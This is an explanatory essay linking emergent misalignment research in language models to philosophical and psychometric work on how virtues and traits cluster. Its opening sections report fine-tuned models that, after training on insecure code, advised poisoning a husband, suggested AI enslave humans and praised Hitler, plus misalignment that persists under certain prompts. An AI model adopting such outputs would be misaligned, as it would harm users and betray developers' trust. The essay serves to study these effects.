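# Human character research as a guide to how traits cluster in language models

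## What is being compared, and why would human character be a guide?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears in a language model after further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The name dates from February 2025. A popular explanation is that human virtues and vices come in bundles, so that someone who cheats customers is also more likely to lie at home, and that a model trained on human writing may have picked up the same bundles. The idea of bundled virtues is ancient (philosophers call its strongest form the unity of the virtues), but people began using it to explain language models only after an accidental finding.

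### The insecure code experiment

Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying with colleagues whether language models can describe habits they have learned. They tested a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, after training it further on 6,000 short exchanges. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), each exchange paired a simple request, such as for a function that copies a file, with code containing a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe. When the team asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it gave 15, a reasonable score for insecure code. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning roughly how well its values fit human ones, it gave 40, which led them to look for signs of misalignment.

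They found it in answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humans. Another advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. On a small set of selected questions (eight, according to Evans's April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*), about 20% of the answers were plainly malicious. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Researchers at OpenAI later reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and also produced it by training on bad advice in other fields.

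Four answers in five were still ordinary, even on the selected questions. The training had made a bad character appear some of the time, rather than replacing the original one.

Several comparisons narrow down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on only 500 distinct insecure examples showed little. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its willingness to refuse. The most telling control kept the same insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the misalignment almost disappeared. The bad code alone therefore cannot explain the advice about antifreeze. Something about the setting, in which the model learned to write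 insecure code without being asked and without telling the user, made the difference. Evans took this as a sign that intention matters. Later experiments have followed up on the idea of permitting the bad act in the prompt.

### Where a model gets a character from

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it behaves as they want. The main tool for this, and the one Betley's team used, is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

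Predicting human writing well requires some grasp of human character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an example from a Claude model, made by their employer Anthropic, that had only been pretrained. They gave it the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he is after the same job. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do this, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what sort of man he was. A character like this, with its bundle of traits, is a persona. A pretrained model can produce a great many personas, including real people, characters from novels and robots from films.

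A chatbot is another character that a language model plays. Developers lay out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's lines. The formal statement of the persona selection model describes later training as weighing evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining leaves the language model with a range of hypotheses (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each training example then raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply, and lowers the weight of the others. The language model's later behaviour reflects the mixture of characters that remains.

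Some invented numbers show how quickly this could work. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than merely careless start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious coder is ten times as likely as a careless one to insert a given security hole. One example moves the odds to 1 to 100, and three make them even. Six thousand would leave no doubt, but the real model still gave mostly decent answers, so actual fine-tuning clearly follows this arithmetic only loosely. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version, that fine-tuning simply is probability updating, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

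On this account, insecure code is connected with a wish to harm humans because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". Someone who plants a security flaw in a beginner's program may be malicious, a saboteur, or habitually sarcastic, and training on such code strengthens all of those characters. The control experiment fits this explanation, because a person who writes insecure code when a teacher asks for it has shown only a willingness to help.

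But the model could have met the demands of its training by becoming malicious about code and staying pleasant about everything else. Evans offers two reasons why it did not. First, every training example pushed the model in the same direction, so nothing kept the rest of the Assistant's character unchanged. Second, as Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) of the 80,000 Hours podcast, someone who is treacherous about Python but good in every other way would be very strange. The pretraining text contains hardly anyone like that, so a generally bad character is the more probable fit. Evans added that there is still no full explanation.

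Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, lists two open questions: whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no persona, and whether the theory will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system with no aims, and all purposeful behaviour comes from the characters it runs.

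One of their experiments fits poorly with the purest form of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage, written in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability task and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the passage with "heads", the harmless outcome, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model split about evenly over many variants. Plain text prediction gives no reason to favor either outcome. Apparently, either the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, or the preferences were never only the Assistant's.

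Other researchers doubt that a new persona is the right description. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that narrow harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* attributes the effect to lost restraint, with the model falling back on what it would have written before it was trained to hold back. A result in Evans's talk is evidence against this second account, because models that have only been pretrained, and so have little restraint to lose, become misaligned after the same fine-tuning. If either account were right, facts about human character would explain less than they seem to.

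### How much more likely?

"More likely" is a claim about correlation. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the quantities rise together exactly along a straight line; at 0, they have no straight-line relationship; and at −1, one falls exactly along a straight line as the other rises.

If honesty and kindness both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the correlation between them (r) is 0, half of the people who are above average in honesty are also above average in kindness. The share rises to about 60% at r = .30 and about 70% at r = .60. It equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians, so it reaches 90% only when r is about .95. At r = .30, which is fairly high for two different traits, about four in ten of the more honest people are below average in kindness.

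People who are extreme on one trait tend to be less extreme on a correlated trait. If honesty and kindness correlate at r = .30, someone two standard deviations above average in honesty, and so more honest than about 98% of people, will typically be 0.6 standard deviations above average in kindness. That makes them kinder than about 73% of people.

When several traits all correlate with one another, researchers often summarise the pattern with a factor, an unobserved variable that they infer from the correlations. Suppose honesty, kindness and diligence correlate at .30 in every pair. A single factor that correlates about .55 with each trait reproduces the whole pattern, since .55 × .55 is about .30. This fit doesn't establish that the factor is a thing inside people, such as "goodness", that makes them honest, kind and diligent. A common cause could produce these correlations, but so could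 traits that reinforce one another, or observers who give likeable people high marks for everything.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies malicious personas in AI, loosely defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities" and suggests using what we already know about humans to reason about the human-like ones. This is sensible, but it leaves open whose correlations the model has and how it acquired them.

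### Three readings of the analogy

A model's traits might hang together as a person's do for three quite different reasons:

- (a) Shared causes. Whatever ties traits together in people also operates in models.
- (b) Learned facts. Models learn from text how traits really correlate in people.
- (c) Learned beliefs. Models learn from text how people believe, or write, that traits correlate.

An invented case shows how the readings lead to different predictions. Suppose novelists and gossips all treat untidy people as dishonest, although untidiness and honesty are in fact unrelated, and we fine-tune a model to be untidy. Its honesty should not change under reading (b), but it should start to lie under reading (c). How novelists and gossips treat untidy people is irrelevant under reading (a), where the outcome depends on whether some process in training affects both traits together.

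Reading (a) is the boldest. Perhaps a child who gets away with one lie learns that lying works in general, and a model rewarded for one deception learns something similar. If so, the relevant human evidence is whether other traits follow when therapy or schooling changes one. The content of the training text would hardly matter, and a model that had never read a description of human character should still show the bundle of traits. Marks and colleagues come close to this reading when they remark that praise for bullying makes a child a bully, while praise for playing a bully in the school play makes a good actor. The comparison assumes that praise teaches a child and a model in much the same way. However, their theory as a whole depends on what the model learns from text, which places it under (b) or (c).

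Taken literally, their sentence about a person who does one thing being more likely to do the other is reading (b). It predicts that a trained change will spread to other traits in proportion to the real correlations between them, which may be small. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of the persona selection model argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who know no better and that skilled saboteurs are rare, so a model with an accurate picture of programmers should have stayed harmless after Betley's training. The commenter suspected that supporters of the theory would have counted that outcome as a success too. One of the authors replied that the training examples do not look like honest slips. By the author's estimate, about one in six inserts, unprompted, a command that gives every user of the machine full rights over a file. The author added that the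 theory requires only a rise in malice compared with the untrained model, however rare malice was to begin with.

That reply explains the direction of the effect better than its content. A real saboteur may well be somewhat crueller than the average programmer. But the fine-tuned models often named Hitler or Stalin when researchers asked for inspiring historical figures, and probably few real saboteurs would.

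A stock villain would, which is the appeal of reading (c). It predicts that traits will spread according to stereotype and reputation, and that the spread will exceed the real correlations wherever stories exaggerate them. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Marks and colleagues. They began a reply on behalf of Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model said the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI takeover. Nothing in its post-training plausibly rewarded an interest in paperclips. Ben Hoffman made a related suggestion, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, that people use the same words of approval and disapproval for code as for conduct, and that a system that compresses human writing will exploit the overlap. But Hoffman also proposed that much of the bad code and bad behaviour in the written record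 shares a real motive, the wish to mess things up on purpose, which would support (b).

Studies of models' internal activity have not yet separated the two. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grows stronger in misaligned versions, and that researchers can turn up or down to produce or suppress misalignment. In ordinary text, the pattern responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, both real (German airmen laughing about their raids on England) and fictional (a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction). Questionnaires may separate the two better because they let researchers compare the sizes of correlations. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) found in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* that larger models exaggerate the correlations between human questionnaire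 scores, as expected under (c), though exaggeration can have other causes.

All three readings could be partly true, and the mixture could differ from one trait to the next.

### What hangs on the answer

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, but if its dispositions are tightly bundled, they could train good conduct in some situations and expect it in the rest. OpenAI's researchers needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring their insecure-code model back to 0% on the same measure of misalignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called the original finding "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it seemed to him that good things were getting tangled up with one another inside the model.

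Because traits are linked in this way, a company that overlooks one kind of bad example, or accidentally rewards cheating on coding tasks, may get a model that behaves worse in general. The damage can also persist after attempts to repair it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour in addition to insecure code passed the standard questions almost perfectly, but still gave bad answers to some of them when the prompt resembled the original coding task. How far a trained behaviour spreads does seem regular enough to predict. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the same relation between behaviour on trained and untrained subjects across several families of models.

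Yudkowsky's optimism was limited from the start. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the result as minor good news that matters little for superintelligence. It argues that whatever the model has learned to treat as "good" may track social approval more closely than goodness, and that having a concept of the good is very different from being driven by it.

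Evans raises a simpler problem, reliability. If a billion people use a chatbot each month and it behaves very badly one time in a thousand, a great many people come to harm. Human traits do not cluster nearly closely enough to provide the reliability needed. Even at a correlation of .60, three in ten people who are above average on one trait are below average on the other.

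## Does having one virtue require having the others?

The oldest claim that virtues occur together is much stronger than a claim that they correlate. Several ancient philosophers held that nobody can have one virtue without having them all, so that there are no honest cowards or brave cheats. Most people who hear this quickly think of a counterexample, as Protagoras does in the Plato dialogue that made the claim famous.

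### One thing or five?

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates asks Protagoras, a celebrated teacher, whether justice, temperance and holiness are parts of virtue or several names for one thing. Protagoras says they are parts. Socrates then asks whether they are like the parts of a face, which differ from one another, or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. Protagoras answers that they are like the parts of a face, and that people can have some without the rest, "since many are brave but unjust" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924).

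Socrates attacks that example near the end of Plato's *Protagoras*. He gets Protagoras to agree that nobody willingly goes towards what he believes to be bad for him. A coward who runs from a war that would be honourable and good to fight must therefore be mistaken about what is dreadful. If cowardice is ignorance of what is dreadful, courage is knowledge of it, and the ignorant but courageous man cannot exist. The argument depends on its first premise, which Socrates admits most people reject, because they think they often know what is best and do something else.

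Scholars still disagree about what Socrates meant. Gregory Vlastos thought that the virtues were distinct, each with its own definition, but inseparable, so that whoever has one has the others. Terry Penner thought that they were identical, so "courage" and "justice" both name knowledge of good and evil. Devereux (1992), in *The Unity of the Virtues in Plato's Protagoras and Laches*, finds that identity is the better reading of the *Protagoras* but not of the *Laches*, another early dialogue. There, the general Nicias defines courage as knowledge of what to fear and what to dare. Socrates shows that this amounts to knowledge of good and evil, which is the whole of virtue. He then rejects the definition because courage is supposed to be only a part of virtue, whereas someone who thought the virtues were identical would have welcomed the result.

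Whether the virtues are identical or distinct but inseparable matters for any comparison with a trained model. If they are identical, they are a single disposition, and changing a person's honesty is the same as changing their courage. If they are distinct but inseparable, there must be a reason no one has one without the others.

### Aristotle's argument

Aristotle thought the virtues were held together by practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to deliberate well about how to act. His idea of a virtue was also demanding. Annas (2023) describes an Aristotelian virtue as a disposition to think, reason, feel and act in certain ways, built up through intelligent practice and by learning from people who already have it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears the inspector does not have the virtue of honesty.

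The argument comes at the end of Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, and has four steps:

1. People have natural leanings towards bravery, fairness and so on from birth, as children and animals do. Without reason these can do harm, as a strong body that cannot see may have a bad fall.
2. A natural leaning becomes a virtue in the strict sense only when practical wisdom guides it.
3. Practical wisdom requires good character. Someone who reasons skilfully towards a bad end is merely clever. A wise person must also see which ends are worth pursuing, and wickedness distorts exactly that.
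4. Practical wisdom is a single quality, and anyone who has it has all the virtues of character.

For Aristotle, anyone who has one virtue in the strict sense has practical wisdom, and anyone who has practical wisdom has all the other virtues. Philosophers call this the reciprocity of the virtues. The virtues are still distinct on this view. Aristotle says Socrates was wrong to think they were forms of practical wisdom but right that they require it.

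A soldier holds a bridge under heavy fire so that his army can finish driving villagers off their land. He masters his fear and chooses his ground well, so he has a natural leaning toward courage and plenty of cleverness. A set of arguments attributed to Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, includes a dilemma that implies he still lacks courage in the strict sense. Sharples reconstructs it in *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias*. Either the soldier does not know what justice requires, and so does not know what is noble, or he knows and does not choose it. In the second case he does not love what is noble, because someone who did would choose it everywhere, just as a lover of wine likes every wine. Either way, he is not holding the bridge because it is noble, which strict courage requires.

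Everybody agrees about what the soldier did at the bridge. When Aristotle refuses to call it courage, he is making a claim about what else the soldier would do. The situation also calls for a different brave act, refusing the order, and a man with no sense of justice will not notice that it does.

A soldier whose government has lied to him about the war is a harder case. His ends may be perfectly good. If his false beliefs mean he lacks practical wisdom, then hardly anyone has it, since even admirable people hold some mistaken political views and act on them.

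Later philosophers kept the thesis but adjusted it. The Stoics supplied the Greek verb for how the virtues imply one another. They also held that virtue is sufficient for happiness. Sharples notes that they would have said the same of a single virtue, because having one brings all the others. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas kept Aristotle's distinction between a natural inclination, which is only the beginning of a virtue, and the complete virtue.

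### Weaker versions

Aristotle's last step is the weakest. Wisdom may require good character, but it is not clear why it would require good character in every respect. *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?* (Bailey, 2010) sets out John McDowell's answer, which is that a real virtue produces only right conduct, and any situation may involve the concerns of several virtues at once. A kind teacher who is insensitive to fairness will eventually do one pupil a favour at another's expense, and that will be a failure of kindness too. Since these concerns can combine in endless ways, a person needs every virtue to be sure of having any one of them.

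Gary Watson accepted these premises but argued that they support a weaker conclusion. On his view, generosity requires a sense of justice only where justice bears on giving. Bailey thinks this correction is sound but small, because a person who understood kindness only where it touched on justice would be very odd.

Wolf (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, locates the unity of the virtues in knowledge rather than character. Virtue involves knowing what matters, and this knowledge is holistic. For example, nobody can properly judge how much a friend's feelings matter without some idea of how much everything else matters. Having one virtue perfectly therefore requires the knowledge that all the others require. This seems to allow for a person who knows exactly what courage requires but cannot bring himself to do it.

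Neera Badhwar makes the largest concession. MacIver's 2021 blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* quotes her limited unity thesis, which has three parts. First, a virtue in one domain of life does not imply any virtue in another, so a woman may be kind to friends and colleagues but not to strangers. Second, a virtue in one domain rules out vice in most others, so she cannot be vicious towards everyone else. Third, each virtue within a domain requires the rest, so if she is kind to her friends, she must also be just and generous towards them.

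In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, Badhwar argues that the original mistake is to assume that practical wisdom is global, so that a person has it everywhere or nowhere. She finds evidence against this in Aristotle, who mentions men who are cowards in battle but face the loss of money with confidence. Aristotle says they only resemble the brave. Badhwar replies that facing financial ruin well is as good a case of courage as any.

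Even the claim that virtues are unified within a domain may be too strong. MacIver imagines a rescuer who is devoted to getting people out of danger but has no patience with their feelings. The thesis would rule nothing out if its defenders could shrink the domain to fit each counterexample, for instance by saying that the rescuer's domain covers only physical safety.

Robert Adams, in *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), rejects the unity of the virtues and allows real virtues to be frail and fragmentary. Another objection targets McDowell's premise that a virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly. If there are moral considerations that no virtue enables a person to detect, then even someone with every virtue will sometimes act wrongly. In that case, the argument that one virtue needs all the others to guarantee right conduct fails.

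### The courage of a murderer

Some opponents of reciprocity simply insist that a bad man can be brave. Philippa Foot, one of the philosophers who revived the study of virtue in the twentieth century, was drawn to this view but resisted it. Her example was a murderer who has to overcome fear to kill. She considered saying that he has courage but that "in him courage is not a virtue" (quoted in Gauthier's *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*).

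Foot compared courage to poison, in a passage that *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) reproduces. A substance can be a poison without acting as one on a given occasion. Similarly, courage is a virtue but does not act as one when a murderer uses it. Foot was willing to say that the murder took courage, and objected only to calling it a courageous act.

The blog Branemrys (2010) replies on behalf of Aquinas, who remarked that a blind horse is better off slow. A man needs the inclinations from which courage begins to be a cold-blooded killer, and they make him worse, just as speed makes a blind horse worse off. On this view, the murderer has something real that would be valuable in a better man, but it isn't the virtue of courage.

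Linda Zagzebski draws the opposite conclusion from a similar thought. She compares a brave Nazi to a cellist who has begun to learn the proper technique and sounds worse for now, but is closer to playing well than someone who keeps to the old, faulty method. Likewise, she argues, the Nazi's bravery makes him worse but puts him closer to moral excellence than a well-meaning coward is, so it counts as a virtue. Bailey objects that a trait that might do good under better direction is not yet an excellence, and concedes that at this point the argument comes down to intuition.

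All sides accept that some people face danger steadily for terrible causes, so little of this disagreement is about how people behave. Predicting conduct requires knowing how common such people are, which cannot be learned from the definition of courage.

### Full virtue and ordinary people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) points out that Plato and Aristotle both thought virtue was rare. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid bad acts because of the penalties and have no notion of what is fine. If they were right, a thesis about full virtue applies to very few people and implies almost nothing about how traits correlate in everyone else.

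The reciprocity thesis can hold even when honesty and kindness are almost uncorrelated. Suppose one person in a thousand is fully virtuous and stands four standard deviations above average in both traits, while in everyone else the two are unrelated. The thesis holds without exception in this population, but the correlation between honesty and kindness is less than .02.

Virtues can also correlate without requiring each other. MacIver compares them to kinds of strength. Someone who can deadlift more than a friend will probably also beat that friend at arm wrestling, though the two use different muscles and neither requires the other. He expects virtues to correlate in a similar way, because a person who wants to do good has a reason to work on all of them.

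This weakens an argument by Rosalind Hursthouse, who observes that we are surprised when a man who ran into a burning building to save a stranger turns out to be a rapist. She thinks our surprise shows that we already believe in some sort of unity among the virtues. But we would also be surprised if we believed the virtues were only moderately correlated, or if, as MacIver suspects, we were merely in the habit of thinking well of heroes.

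Bailey's own proposal is more useful for anyone studying real people. She thinks virtues cluster according to how much attention and practice they share. Kindness, generosity and compassion all require a person to notice how things are for someone else, so they should develop together. Honesty and justice are linked more loosely, and she can easily imagine a very just person who tells small lies. This is an armchair claim, but it predicts strong links between virtues in the same cluster and weak ones between, say, kindness and temperance.

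### Vices do not need each other

Even if having one virtue requires having them all, nobody can have all the vices at once. Aristotle placed each virtue between two opposite failings. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between meanness and wastefulness. Each vice therefore excludes its opposite. The arguments attributed to Alexander include this point, and Sharples notes that a person could still have half of the vices.

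Reciprocity implies that someone with one vice lacks every virtue in the strict sense. A habitual liar, for example, is not fully kind. But hardly anyone is fully kind, and falling short of full kindness is very different from being cruel. If liars do tend to be cruel, something other than reciprocity must explain it, such as an indifference to other people that encourages both lying and cruelty.

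### Does the insecure-code model bear the thesis out?

Dan Kagan-Kans raised this ancient question in a New York Times guest essay of 10 March 2026 about a model that turned malicious after training on insecure code. *How 6,000 Bad Coding Lessons Turned a Chatbot Evil* (2026), a post on the Eastern Michigan University course blog Writing, Rhetoric, and AI, summarises the essay and links the experiment to questions about morality that go back to Plato and Aristotle. The post's writer calls most of the discussion speculative and remarks that the model's conduct reflects how humans talk about character, which is not quite the same as how they behave.

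*Sorry, Charlie, StarKist Wants AI With Good Taste*, a column on the trade site DevOps.com, goes further. It cites Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas in support of the view that nobody can stay deeply virtuous in one part of life and deeply corrupt in another for long, though it acknowledges that neural networks may have little to do with human psychology. The column's claim is a prediction about how corruption spreads over time, whereas Aristotle's argument for reciprocity is only about what a person must have to count as virtuous.

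The experiment resembles the reciprocity thesis more than it supports it. Vice spread in the model, and reciprocity gives no reason for one vice to bring another. Nor had anyone shown that GPT-4o had a full virtue to lose. Badhwar's version, probably the easiest to defend for human beings, fits worst. It allows a person to be bad in one domain and decent in another, whereas the model went from writing bad code to recommending murder in advice about a marriage.

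The mechanism looks different as well. One expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* suggested that the link could arise because forums where people share insecure code also discuss other crimes. If so, the model's vices go together because they appear on the same pages, which has nothing to do with practical wisdom. Mowshowitz noticed that the model seemed to choose whatever would sound most evil at that moment, rather than being evil strategically. The idea of a villain gives such a character a unity that Aristotle's vices lack.

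Aristotle's account fits the evidence better on one detail. He held that a just act makes a person just only if they choose it for its own sake, and that people with quite different characters can do the same act. This fits the control in which training a model on the same insecure code did little damage to its character when the code was requested for teaching.

A proper test of reciprocity would start by training a model for one virtue alone, such as honesty. Researchers could then give the model cases in which kindness also matters, such as telling a patient about a poor prognosis. McDowell's argument implies that even if the model answered plain factual questions well, it would get the honesty itself wrong in these cases, by being blunt where an honest and kind doctor would be careful.

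## Is there a general factor of good personality?

Aristotle's thesis concerned the few people who have full virtue, whereas personality psychologists study everyone else. In most of their data, desirable traits go together, though weakly. Some psychologists propose a general factor of personality, a single dimension spanning all of personality, from people with mostly desirable traits to people with mostly undesirable ones. Others think this factor is largely a product of how psychologists collect and analyse their data.

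### Five traits, then two, then one

Research on the general factor usually starts from the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality psychologists settled on in the 1980s:

- Openness (having a vivid imagination, enjoying difficult reading)
- Conscientiousness (following a schedule, getting chores done)
- Extraversion (starting conversations, making friends easily)
- Agreeableness (sympathising with others, helping them)
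- Neuroticism (panicking easily, having frequent mood swings)

The opposite of neuroticism is emotional stability. Counting the trait in that direction makes the high end of all five desirable.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who works on bias in personality ratings, explained in a 2019 post on the blog Replication Index that the Big Five are independent by design, because the statistical method behind them forces its components to be unrelated. Questionnaire scores for the five traits can still correlate. Researchers get an extraversion score by adding up a person's answers to the extraversion questions, and some of those answers also reflect other traits. Calling oneself adventurous may indicate both extraversion and openness. In one online sample that Schimmack analysed, all ten correlations among the five scores were positive once neuroticism was reversed, ranging from .11 to .27 with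 an average of .17.

In 1997 John Digman analysed correlations among the Big Five traits in 14 sets of data. He found that agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability formed one group, which later researchers named Stability, and that extraversion and openness formed another, which they named Plasticity. When other researchers reanalysed the same data in *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*, the two-factor model fitted badly or gave impossible estimates in almost all 14 sets. But the idea caught on, and because Stability and Plasticity correlated with each other, some researchers looked for a single factor above them. Janek Musek reported one in 2007, and Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing argued for it in a series of papers from 2008.

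### Why the first component looks so large

Musek's original evidence was the size of the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the traits that captures the most variation among people.

Suppose that k traits all correlate at r, and that each has a variance of 1. Their total variance is k. By symmetry, the first component weights them equally. The plain sum of the traits has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, which is 1 for each trait plus r for each pair counted in both orders. Rescaling the sum so that it is comparable with a single trait means dividing by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The component's share of the total variance is therefore

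(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With five traits and r = .20, one dimension accounts for 36% of the total variance. The share would already be 20% if the traits were unrelated, since each is a fifth of the total. At r = .20, only about 56% of the people who are above average on one trait are above average on another.

The formula can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the average correlation from the first component's share. In *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, Revelle and Wilt (2010) list that share for several data sets that supporters of a general factor have used. It is 40% in Digman's data and 50% in one of Musek's data sets. For five traits, those shares imply average correlations of at most .25 and .38.

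### The case for a real trait

The largest body of evidence in favour comes from van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010). In *The General Factor of Personality*, they pooled correlations among the Big Five from 212 samples with 144,117 people, and found support for two broad factors, Stability and Plasticity, and for a general factor above both. In a separate study, supervisors gave better performance ratings to people who scored higher on the general factor.

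Supporters put a lot of weight on evidence that the general factor predicts outcomes outside the questionnaire. They argue that a mere habit of describing oneself in flattering terms should not do so. *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?* (van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu, 2021) cites links to leadership, social status and objectively measured delinquency. *The general factor of personality and job performance* (Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .34 between the factor and various measures of performance, higher than for any of the Big Five. Extraversion's correlation with overall performance fell from .15 to −.01 once the general factor was removed.

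These results show that the questionnaire scores reflect more than self-flattery, but they are weaker evidence that a single cause underlies all five traits. If five unrelated traits each correlate .15 with job performance, their sum will correlate .15 × √5, or .34, with it. Once that sum is held constant, each trait's correlation with performance drops to zero. Pelt's team used a factor model rather than a plain sum, so this example does not reconstruct their analysis. But it shows that a broad score can predict performance better than its parts, and appear to account for their predictive power, even when the parts have no common cause.

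The leading proposal for the common cause is social effectiveness, or emotional intelligence, which means understanding feelings and social situations and being able and willing to use that understanding. Van der Linden's group describes two people with the same inborn tendency to be anxious. The one with more emotional intelligence manages the anxiety better and so gets a lower neuroticism score. The same skill would also help a person restrain anger and impulsiveness and seem friendlier and more reliable, which would shift all five scores slightly in the desirable direction.

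van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, tested this on 142 sets of data with 36,268 people. They concluded that the general factor is very similar to trait emotional intelligence, and perhaps the same thing. However, researchers measure trait emotional intelligence by asking people to describe themselves, just as they measure the Big Five. With ability tests, where people have to solve emotional problems, the same meta-analysis found a correlation of only about .28. If the factor is a social skill, that is rather low.

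### How general is it?

Revelle and Wilt object that supporters of a general factor have been measuring the wrong thing, namely how much variance the first component explains. If three measures of diligence correlate at .75 with one another, three measures of sociability do the same, and diligence and sociability are uncorrelated, the first component explains 42% of the variance. It would also explain 42% if all six measures correlated equally at .30, but only then would all six share a general factor.

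They recommend a statistic called hierarchical omega, which is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from a factor common to all the measures. In the example, it is 0 for the two separate groups and .72 for the six equally related measures. They then compared eight personality data sets with five sets of mental ability tests, where most psychologists accept a general factor. These are the averages:

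| | Personality | Mental ability |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of variance | 42% | 44% |
| General factor's share of the total score (hierarchical omega) | 38% | 73% |
| General factor's share of the average single measure | 16% | 33% |

The first components are almost the same size, which is why personality looked so much like intelligence. The second row exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the ability batteries contain more tests (9 to 24, against five for most of the personality data), and omega rises with the number of tests even when the tests are no more closely related. The last row doesn't have this problem, and the general factor in personality is still only half as strong as in ability.

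Even 38% may be too high. On mental tests, more correct answers are always better, but with personality the analyst decides which end of a trait counts as high, and can flip a trait to make its correlations positive. Revelle and Wilt simulated data with five unrelated factors, with some questions pointing in opposite directions, and got an omega of .25 when the true value was 0.

Correlations this weak also do not determine a single general factor. Two researchers could calculate different general factors that fit the same data equally well but rank people differently. In the typical ability battery, the two rankings would have to correlate at .50 or more, but in typical personality data they could correlate at −.20. Revelle and Wilt concluded that there is no general factor of personality "that is worth talking about."

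Musek (2017), in *The Overall Strength of the GFP*, replied with 21 data sets, in most of which omega exceeded .50. The disagreement depends on how many lower factors the analyst chooses to put between the five traits and the general one before calculating omega. Musek used three, the software's default, and the values average .57. Musek also reported results for two lower factors, which range from .07 to .67 and average .41, close to Revelle and Wilt's figure.

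Revelle and Wilt have the stronger argument. They had already pointed out that five traits are too few for three lower factors. Five traits give only ten correlations, but a three-factor model has twelve independent quantities to estimate, so the data cannot determine them all. Even two lower factors require an extra assumption about how each relates to the general factor. In one of their examples, different assumptions moved omega from .09 to .41 without changing the model's fit.

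### Asking more than one person

Most of these figures come from self-reports. People with a high opinion of themselves may choose the flattering answer to every question, and if enough do, unrelated traits will correlate.

One remedy is to have two people rate the same person and compare one rater's score for one trait with the other rater's score for a different trait. For example, Ann rates how calm she is, and her brother rates how kind she is. Ann's flattering view of herself can't raise both scores, because her brother gives the second one. Suppose that, across many such pairs, people's ratings of their own calmness correlate at .04 with a sibling's ratings of their kindness, while the two raters' scores for the same trait correlate at .40. Dividing .04 by .40 gives an estimate of .10 for the real correlation between calmness and kindness, whereas the correlation within each rater's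 own answers might easily be .20.

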